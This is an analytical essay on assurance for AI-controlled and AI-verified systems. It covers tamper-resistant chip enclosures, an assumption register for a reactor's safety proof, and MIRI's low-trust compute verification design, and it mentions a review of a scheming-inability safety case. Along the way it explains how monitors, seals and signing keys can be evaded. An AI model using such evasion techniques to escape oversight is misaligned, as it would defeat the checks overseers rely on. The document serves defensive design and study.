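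A responsive enclosure needs other sensors besides a mesh. Petrie and Aarne suggest ones that detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches and temperature, spread out so that disabling one doesn't disable the rest. Temperature matters partly because cold memory can hold its contents for a while after losing power. A battery keeps the sensors running during transport or a power cut.

For AI chips, erasing keys may not be enough, since an owner might willingly lose them to keep an unrestricted chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider destroying the chip with a surge from a capacitor, permanently changing tiny switches inside it, or igniting a reactive coating on its surface. A reactor instrument has no such value to a thief, so erasing its key is enough.

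They found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and knew of no public break of any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost they find hard to estimate. Their AI enclosure was still a design when they wrote, and tamper-evident and tamper-responsive versions had yet to be developed. Surviving many attacks does not prove that an enclosure would detect every method of entry.

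Heat makes tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips difficult to design. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts, and an attacker could insert tools through air vents. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, or using a closed liquid loop that transfers its heat at the enclosure wall. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but one failed part might force someone to open it, and a breach would expose every chip inside.

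The reactor's instrument gives off very little heat, so its box can be solid. Its weak point is the hole for the thermocouple's wire. The box protects everything from the amplifier onwards, but the fan, the ice pack and a false voltage on the wire all act outside it.

An enclosure for the proof verifier's computer must contain both the processor and the memory modules, because an interposer fits between them. Such an enclosure would make the brief visit that DDRop requires much harder to hide. It wouldn't stop Mior, which needs no interposer.

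### Paying for false alarms

Each of these checks will sometimes stop a healthy reactor. A challenge that runs every second and gives a false alarm once in a million runs will produce about 32 false alarms a year. If real tampering happens once in ten years, operators will see more than 300 false alarms for each real case, and they may well stop investigating alarms.

Stricter rules can also bring too little benefit to justify their drawbacks. Suppose again that the three thermocouples share a tenth of their false readings, and that each also reads falsely high 1% of the time, with a tenth of those readings shared too. The numbers below assume that any falsely high result stops the heater.

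| Rule | Dangerous low result | Heater stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | 0.12% of the time | 0.12%, or 11 hours a year |
| Highest reading | 0.10% of the time | 2.8%, or 10 days a year |

For random faults, using the highest reading loses more than nine extra days of production and adds almost no safety, because the shared causes dominate under both rules. But it still works against someone who can falsify exactly two of the three thermocouples, whereas the vote fails. The plant should choose between the rules based on the agreed threat.

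False alarms do more harm when the response can't be undone. If 100,000 AI chips sit in responsive enclosures and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm per year, the owner will lose about two chips a week to false alarms. Petrie and Aarne include a low false alarm rate among their design goals. They roughly guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from the top. At the reactor, a false zeroisation requires a visit from the inspector, a new key and a new key certificate. If that takes two days and each of four enclosures has one false alarm in ten years, the plant loses a little under a day of production a year.

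An attacker who wants to halt the plant can also trigger the alarms on purpose by scratching the mesh, jamming the "all OK" codes or warming one thermometer. Al-Eryani proves that when too many channels are open to attack, every monitor that depends on them must sometimes either miss a dangerous state or interrupt a safe one. A monitor that accounts for all the states consistent with its readings can always interrupt rather than miss a dangerous state, but an attacker who can push the system close to its limit still controls when it interrupts.

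The reactor can tolerate this better than most systems because cooling it is safe. An aircraft can't switch off its controls in flight, and an incubator that stops heating puts the baby at risk. Such systems must keep working through an attack, so they need the full 2s + 1 sensors. Even at the reactor, each needless stop gives the plant's operators a reason to loosen a threshold or bypass a sensor, so the regulator should have to approve any change to either.

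## Recording the assumptions in the certificate and acting when they fail

A regulator can judge a change to a threshold only if someone wrote down the old threshold and the reason for it. The same is true of every other assumption in the reactor's proof. If a certificate covered them all with one sentence, such as "the sensors are assumed to be secure", nobody could test it and nobody would be responsible for keeping it true.

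### Seven things to write down

A testable claim includes a quantity, a limit and a period. For example, assumption A2, about the thermocouple and its wiring, could be written as "whenever the heater is on, the voltage at the amplifier's terminals corresponds to the junction temperature to within 0.5 °C." Two engineers with good instruments would agree on whether that was true on a given afternoon.

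The entry then lists the abilities it assumes an attacker lacks, and the evidence. The assumptions should cover the attacks that the evidence does not. For example, if the engineers have transmitted radio waves at 4 watts from a metre away, at every frequency they could, and the reading barely moved, the entry needs to exclude only stronger or closer transmitters.

Each entry also needs a named owner, a person or body who can check the claim and gains nothing if it is false. The plant's own staff can check for ordinary wear, but they shouldn't vouch that the plant hasn't tampered with anything.

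The engineers can calculate an expiry date for wear. If calibration leaves an error of up to 0.2 °C and the thermocouple drifts by up to 0.05 °C a month, the claim lasts (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.05 = 6 months. They can't calculate a date for tampering, so they have to take it from the inspection schedule, and the entry should expire at once if a new attack is published. The heater should turn off when an entry expires. Dalrymple and colleagues propose much the same for whole AI systems in a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of their framework. The system runs for a fixed time, then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

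The last two items are a monitor and the action to take on failure. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes research on writing assumptions about the environment in a form that works both in the proof and as a monitor during operation, which avoids having two versions that become inconsistent. The monitor must still work when the assumption it checks is false, so an "all OK" code signed with the reactor's key can't be used to detect that someone has stolen the key.

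### The reactor's register

Suppose the engineers have adopted the better ideas described so far. They have removed the fan. A thermocouple at the wall and a resistance thermometer in the core each have their own sealed box, signing chip and supplier, and the proof uses the higher reading. An interlock cuts the heater if the stirrer stops or the cooling jacket comes on. A neutral host houses the proof verifier's computer, and four of the log's five witnesses must sign.

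At any given time, it is then enough for one of the two instruments to meet all five assumptions, A1 to A4 and A6. The details below are invented.

| | Claim | Abilities excluded | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | With the stirrer on and the jacket off, all the contents are within 0.8 °C of the sensor | Heating or cooling both sensors at once | Tests with a movable probe; tests of the interlock |
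| A2 | The signal at the amplifier matches the sensor's temperature to within 0.5 °C | Touching both wires; transmitting above 4 watts or within a metre | Calibration; radio tests |
| A3 | The amplifier and its terminals add at most 0.3 °C | Opening both boxes unnoticed; altering both suppliers' parts | Calibration; a spare of each box taken apart |
| A4 | The converter and the approved program add at most 0.4 °C | Changing the program or processor in both boxes | Code review; reference hashes |
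| A5 | Each answer uses a conversion made after the challenge, and stored times are right to within ten seconds | Controlling the regulator's time source | Design review; audit of the time source |
| A6 | Only this chip has its key, and it signs only this instrument's readings | Extracting keys from both closed boxes | Inspector's record of the key's creation; a paid attack on a spare box |
| A7 | No records are missing from any run | None, as long as A6 holds | Sequence numbers; tests of the counter through power cuts |
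| A8 | At most two of the five witnesses would sign conflicting checkpoints | Corrupting three witnesses | Separate owners and contracts |
| A9 | One named processor runs the approved proof verifier, with its memory and keys untouched | Physical or administrative access, including before delivery | Delivery checks; the host's access records |
| A10 | The contents never warm faster than 3 °C per minute | Altering old records or steering old runs | Records of past runs |

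Every failure turns the heater off, so the last column of the next table gives only what happens after that.

| | Owner | Expires | Monitor | Further action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Insurer's engineer | After 12 months, or when the vessel changes | Alarm if the two readings differ by over 4 °C | Inspect the vessel |
| A2 | Outside calibration laboratory | After 6 months | The same comparison | Suspect readings since the last calibration |
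| A3 | Outside calibration laboratory | After 6 months | The same comparison; wire mesh in the box | Replace the box |
| A4 | Regulator's software assessor | After 12 months, or at an update | Attestation at every restart | Suspect readings since the last sound check |
| A5 | Regulator | After 12 months | A second time source | Suspect stored times since the two last agreed |
| A6 | Regulator's inspector | After 12 months | Daily inspection; mesh that erases the key | Revoke the key |
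| A7 | Insurer's engineer | After 12 months | Hourly count of records | Treat the gap as a possible fast run |
| A8 | Regulator | When a witness changes owner | Daily comparison of checkpoints | Close the log and start another |
| A9 | Neutral host | After 6 months, or at a new attack | Cameras and access records | Change machines and recheck logged proofs |
| A10 | Insurer's engineer | After 12 months, or with a new recipe or supplier | Alarm if the readings rise too fast | Use 4 °C per minute until new tests |

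A single comparison of two readings monitors the first three entries. Anyone who can lower both readings together can evade the check on all three, so A1 explicitly rules out that ability. With only one thermocouple, A1 would have been the weakest entry in the register.

A10 is currently the weakest assumption. An inspector can examine a box or a computer today, but nobody can now check the thermocouple's behavior during a run three years ago, before the plant had the second thermometer or the witnesses. The AI controller may have been running the reactor then. A10 also covers future runs, and a purer batch of raw material might react faster than any before it.

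Its monitor is also poor. Each reading can be wrong by 2 °C, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by 4 °C. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must wait until the reading has risen by more than 3t + 4 °C in t minutes. If the contents warm at 4 °C per minute, the alarm takes more than four minutes to sound when both readings have the same error, and more than eight in the worst case. A heating block lasts five minutes, so it can end before the alarm sounds.

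The engineers can avoid much of this by accepting lower production. If the proof assumes 4 °C per minute, the condition becomes R + 2 + 20 < 150, and the heater may run only below 128 °C instead of 133 °C. They could also have an outside laboratory use a calorimeter to measure the heat from the most reactive permitted recipe, which would be the first evidence for A10 that doesn't come from the plant's own records.

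### Common Criteria security targets

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has long required product makers to write down their assumptions. The maker writes a security target, which describes what the product protects, the threats against it, and what the maker assumes about the product's surroundings, such as the building, the staff or the network connections. The assumptions cannot concern the product itself, because that is what the evaluators examine.

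Evaluators treat the assumptions as true without testing them. They check that each one corresponds to an objective for the operating environment, such as providing a locked room, which the buyer must then meet. A security target doesn't have to specify a monitor for each assumption or a response if one fails.

A product can carry a Common Criteria certificate whether its evaluation treats physical attack as a threat or assumes that it will not happen. The standard template for network devices assumes that the device has physical protection and that nobody physically attacks it. The template for smart-card chips lists probing and manipulation as threats, so evaluators have to consider whether the chip resists them. The engineers should check that physical attack is listed as a threat for the reactor's signing chip. If the evaluation assumes that there will be no physical attack, it adds no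 evidence for A6.

### Doubts in Assurance 2.0

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The definition in ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), includes explicit assumptions. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a strict version in which every claim must follow logically from the claims beneath it. The lowest level consists of evidence, assumptions marked as such, arguments developed separately, and doubts that reviewers have decided to accept.

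Anyone with a concern about a claim attaches a doubt to it. The doubt is investigated and either dismissed or refined into a "defeater", a specific objection with its own supporting argument. If the defeater turns out to be wrong, it can stay in the case as a comment for later reviewers. If it is right, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a residual doubt.

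Until someone resolves the challenge to a claim, that claim and every claim that rests on it count as "unsupported". Suppose researchers publish a new attack on the proof verifier's processor. The attack casts doubt on A9, so both A9 and the claim that the next heating block is safe become unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby do not call the higher claims false, because "if A9 holds, the block is safe" does not imply that the block is dangerous when A9 fails. The contents may be fine, but the plant no longer has a justification for heating them.

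Operators who want to restart a plant will be tempted to dismiss doubts quickly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that records each defeater's severity, underlying assumptions and written rationale, so that reviewers can audit the defeater even after someone has dismissed it. Outsiders can also argue against the safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine an argument that an AI model could not scheme against its overseers. They checked the logic and also thought up plausible counter-cases, of which they developed the three most promising. A reactor regulator could commission the best available argument that the reactor's contents will pass 150 °C while all ten entries look healthy.

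Combining confidence in separate claims is harder. One simple method multiplies the confidence in all the lowest-level claims, so ten assumptions held with 99% confidence give 90.4%. Leaving one off the list raises the result to 91.4%, so an incomplete register scores higher. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this problem and guard against it by checking the logic first, since deleting a claim that the argument needs leaves a gap. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use. They had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

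Accepted doubts need a risk assessment, but a convincing one may be impossible for novel attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found this in a worked example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where the hazards were unknown in advance. This is another reason for the register to name excluded abilities instead of giving probabilities.

### What the EU AI Act asks of logs

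Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record certain details, such as the start and end of each use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

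Article 12 does not require tamper evidence or mention signatures, hash chains or witnesses. A plant could satisfy its wording with a file that its own staff can edit. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That might cover an outsider who breaks into the log, but probably not an operator who rewrites it.

The reactor's controller could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the plant's operator would have to check when they apply. Either way, keeping logs for six months would give very little support to A10 if the logs can be edited.

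### A design for states that distrust each other

A plant has to admit its regulator's inspectors. Two states that agree to limit AI development might distrust each other's inspectors as well as each other's chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for this situation:

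1. Simple devices called network taps hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state.
2. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them.
4. In an isolated room at the data centre, computers belonging to each state repeat the calculation and check it against the rules.
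5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Random sampling can work well. If the inspecting state checks a random 1% of workloads and the other side runs 300 forbidden ones, the chance of checking at least one forbidden workload is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, but only if the taps captured all the traffic.

Cankaya sorts the assumptions by how much attention each one needs.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
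|---|---|
| Watch continuously | People entering and the devices they touch; the taps' cabling; radio and sound from the servers; the perimeter |
| Inspect at random | Optical parts such as fibre splitters; the monitoring sensors; who made each device; any seals |
| Never trust, even after inspection | Chips that the relying state did not make and assemble; software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify |

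This design requires physical security, with guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the devices are the right ones and correctly wired. Seals, signing keys and chips with unclonable physical fingerprints may add protection, but Cankaya does not let the system rely on any of them as its only defence. That seems right, given how quickly people have defeated seals and extracted keys. Even with perfect seals and keys, somebody would have to watch the cables, because a tap's signature can't show whether a second cable runs around the tap, just as a thermocouple's signature can't show that someone has cooled it.

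The design doesn't need to catch every violation. It assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L the cost of getting caught and G the gain. If getting caught costs twenty times the gain, p only has to exceed 5%. But L shrinks if the cheat can blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice. Traffic that is missing or does not match its hash counts as a failed challenge. If a repeated calculation gives a different result, or the two sides' computers disagree, an investigation follows.

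The draft doesn't specify what that investigation would involve, which it treats as a partly political question, or how to install the system securely. In the reactor's register, these gaps would be blanks under "action" and "evidence", respectively. The missing action is more serious. An ambiguous fault at the reactor can be handled by turning off the heater and losing some production, but a treaty has no equivalent response, and an accusation based on such a fault could end the agreement.

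Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, spread trust more widely, over six largely independent layers: security features in the AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has progressed a good deal. The other three need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. A whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

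If each layer caught half of all violations independently, the six together would catch 98.4%. If one corrupt team of guards could defeat all three technical layers, those three would count as one, and the figure would fall to 93.8%. Most of Cankaya's defences depend on the same guarded building, so layers that rely on people elsewhere would complement them. The reactor could add such a layer cheaply. A confidential phone line for fitters and operators might be the best protection against tampering by a colleague with an ice pack.

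### Withdrawing past conclusions

When an assumption in the register turns out to be false, the engineers have to decide how far back the problem goes. The suspect period starts at the last successful check that would have failed if the assumption had already been false. Checks that could not have detected the problem don't count, however regularly they were done.

| Discovery | What becomes unsupported | What survives |
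|---|---|---|
| Someone copied a signing key | Readings signed since the last good evidence that the key was safe | Records under earlier witnessed checkpoints |
| Someone deceived a sensor | All its readings since the last independent check of the temperature | Readings from unaffected instruments |
| The proof verifier had a flaw | Every verdict since the flaw appeared, but no readings | Verdicts that a corrected program reaches again from the logged proofs |
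| Three witnesses colluded | Records that only the witnesses protected from rewriting | Records whose hashes someone else holds |

Dated checkpoints help most after a key theft, because the thief can't place a backdated reading under an old checkpoint. Even within the suspect period, if checkpoints were made every minute, a forger had to insert the false record at the time, without knowing which readings would later matter. If a sensor was deceived, checkpoints only establish the dates of its readings, which lets the engineers separate readings taken before the last calibration from later ones.

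Suppose a laboratory calibrates the wall thermocouple on 1 February, and on 10 June an inspector finds a small circuit attached to its wire. The suspect period is 129 days, or up to 37,152 heating blocks. The core thermometer's records may show that the contents stayed below 150 °C throughout. If they don't, the plant can no longer claim that the vessel stayed within its limits, and someone should examine the vessel for heat damage.

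The false readings may also have affected the warming rate, r. If the engineers updated r on 1 April from the wall thermocouple's February and March readings, every proof since then depends on the suspect records, even those that used a sound live reading from the core. The engineers should use the core thermometer's records for those weeks, or use 4 °C per minute in the proof until they have new measurements. Just deleting the suspect records and recalculating r would be a mistake, because the false readings may have hidden the fastest run.

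People won't reliably trace such connections from memory, so each conclusion should list the records and register entries it depends on. A program can then find everything that depends on a failed entry. The survey of related work in *Towards Continuous Assurance* describes ReASSURE, a method that finds the parts of an assurance case affected by an update or a persistent alert and uses cost to help decide which evidence to renew first. Speed may matter more as AI tools produce more of the evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that changes may come too fast for people to maintain an assurance case by hand, and recommends tracking changed assumptions and the events that invalidate a conclusion.

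### Whether physical security can be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to replace some of these assumptions with proofs. They want formal models of tamper detection as well as provably valid sensors. A device might sense temperature, radiation, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise contract would specify when it must warn other devices and when it must erase its secrets. Their ideal is "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". They admit that self-destructing components would also give an attacker a way to disable the device.

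A modest proof of this kind is easy. Suppose the wall of the reactor's instrument box contains parallel wires 0.1 mm wide, with their centres 0.5 mm apart. Any straight round hole at least 0.6 mm wide must cut right through a wire, because the hole's centre is at most 0.25 mm from the middle of the nearest wire and the wire's far edge is 0.05 mm beyond that. But the proof doesn't cover a 0.3 mm drill, or someone who uncovers a wire and bridges it before cutting, and the engineers would have to describe every possible attack before they could write a proof that covers them all.

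Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs concern symbols, not the world. In a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he writes that they will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also asks how anyone would know that a real machine matches the one in the proof, since the factory might, for example, have put the wires 0.7 mm apart instead of at the distance the proof assumes.

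Omohundro has replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever already exists. The reactor example supports this, because removing the fan and adding an interlock replaced a difficult model of heat flow with claims that an inspector can test in an afternoon. The reply is weaker for things that nobody designs, such as visitors and the weather.

He also argues that physics has a complete formal description of everyday matter, and that proofs can use general laws, such as conservation of energy, without simulating every particle. Suppose the contents start at 20 °C, the complete reaction can warm them by at most 60 °C, and a limiter cuts the heater off once it has supplied enough energy to warm them by another 65 °C. With no other source of heat, the contents can't exceed 145 °C, whatever the thermometers show. This is an improvement because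 the proof no longer needs live readings, but it still assumes that someone weighed the ingredients correctly and that the energy meter is accurate. We can use physics to predict exactly how an ice pack would affect a thermocouple, but not whether someone will put one there.

Tegmark and Omohundro base a stronger claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. However, the theorem only guarantees a violation in some model of the axioms, which may not match the real plant. If the axioms don't rule out visitors, one model contains a visitor who cools both thermometers, so the safety claim has no proof even at a plant nobody ever visits. Adding "nobody touches the thermometers" as an axiom may make a proof possible,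 but then somebody has to make sure the axiom is true.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends Dalrymple and colleagues differently. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but answers that the model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The claim that a temperature is below 50 °C can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. The reactor's limits of 2 °C and 3 °C per minute work this way. But a cautious model is reliable only under the conditions its authors considered. The fan allowance of 20 °C worked the same way, and it was large enough in summer but too small in January.

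The defence against the remaining errors is a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a safer controller if they disagree. In the earlier run with the fan, the readings never rose faster than 3 °C per minute, so this monitor would have detected nothing while the contents reached 165 °C. Such a monitor helps only if it has an instrument that the same interference can't affect.

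Cryptographic authentication can answer Dickson's question about the machine by tying a proof to a particular system, provided the hardware is free of tampering. That condition is assumption A9 for the reactor. Researchers have forged attestation reports on several processors. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee will need intensive and continuous physical inspection, and the MIRI design requires much the same.

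The two sides therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. The defenders' best point is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Whether that is enough depends on how many assumptions remain and whether anyone has the resources to inspect them. Ten recorded assumptions are manageable for one vessel in one building. The defenders themselves consider the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.
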